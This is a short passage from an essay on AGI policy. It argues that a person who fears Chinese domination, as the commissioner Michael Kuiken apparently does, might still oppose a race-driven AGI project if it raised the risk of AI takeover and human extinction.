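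Values matter more in disagreements with people who see AGI mainly as a contest with China, such as Michael Kuiken, the commissioner behind the 2024 recommendation. A person can share all his fears about China and still think human extinction would be much worse than Chinese domination. By that person's values, a project that made Chinese victory less likely but AI takeover more likely could do more harm than good, even if it worked exactly as Kuiken hoped.
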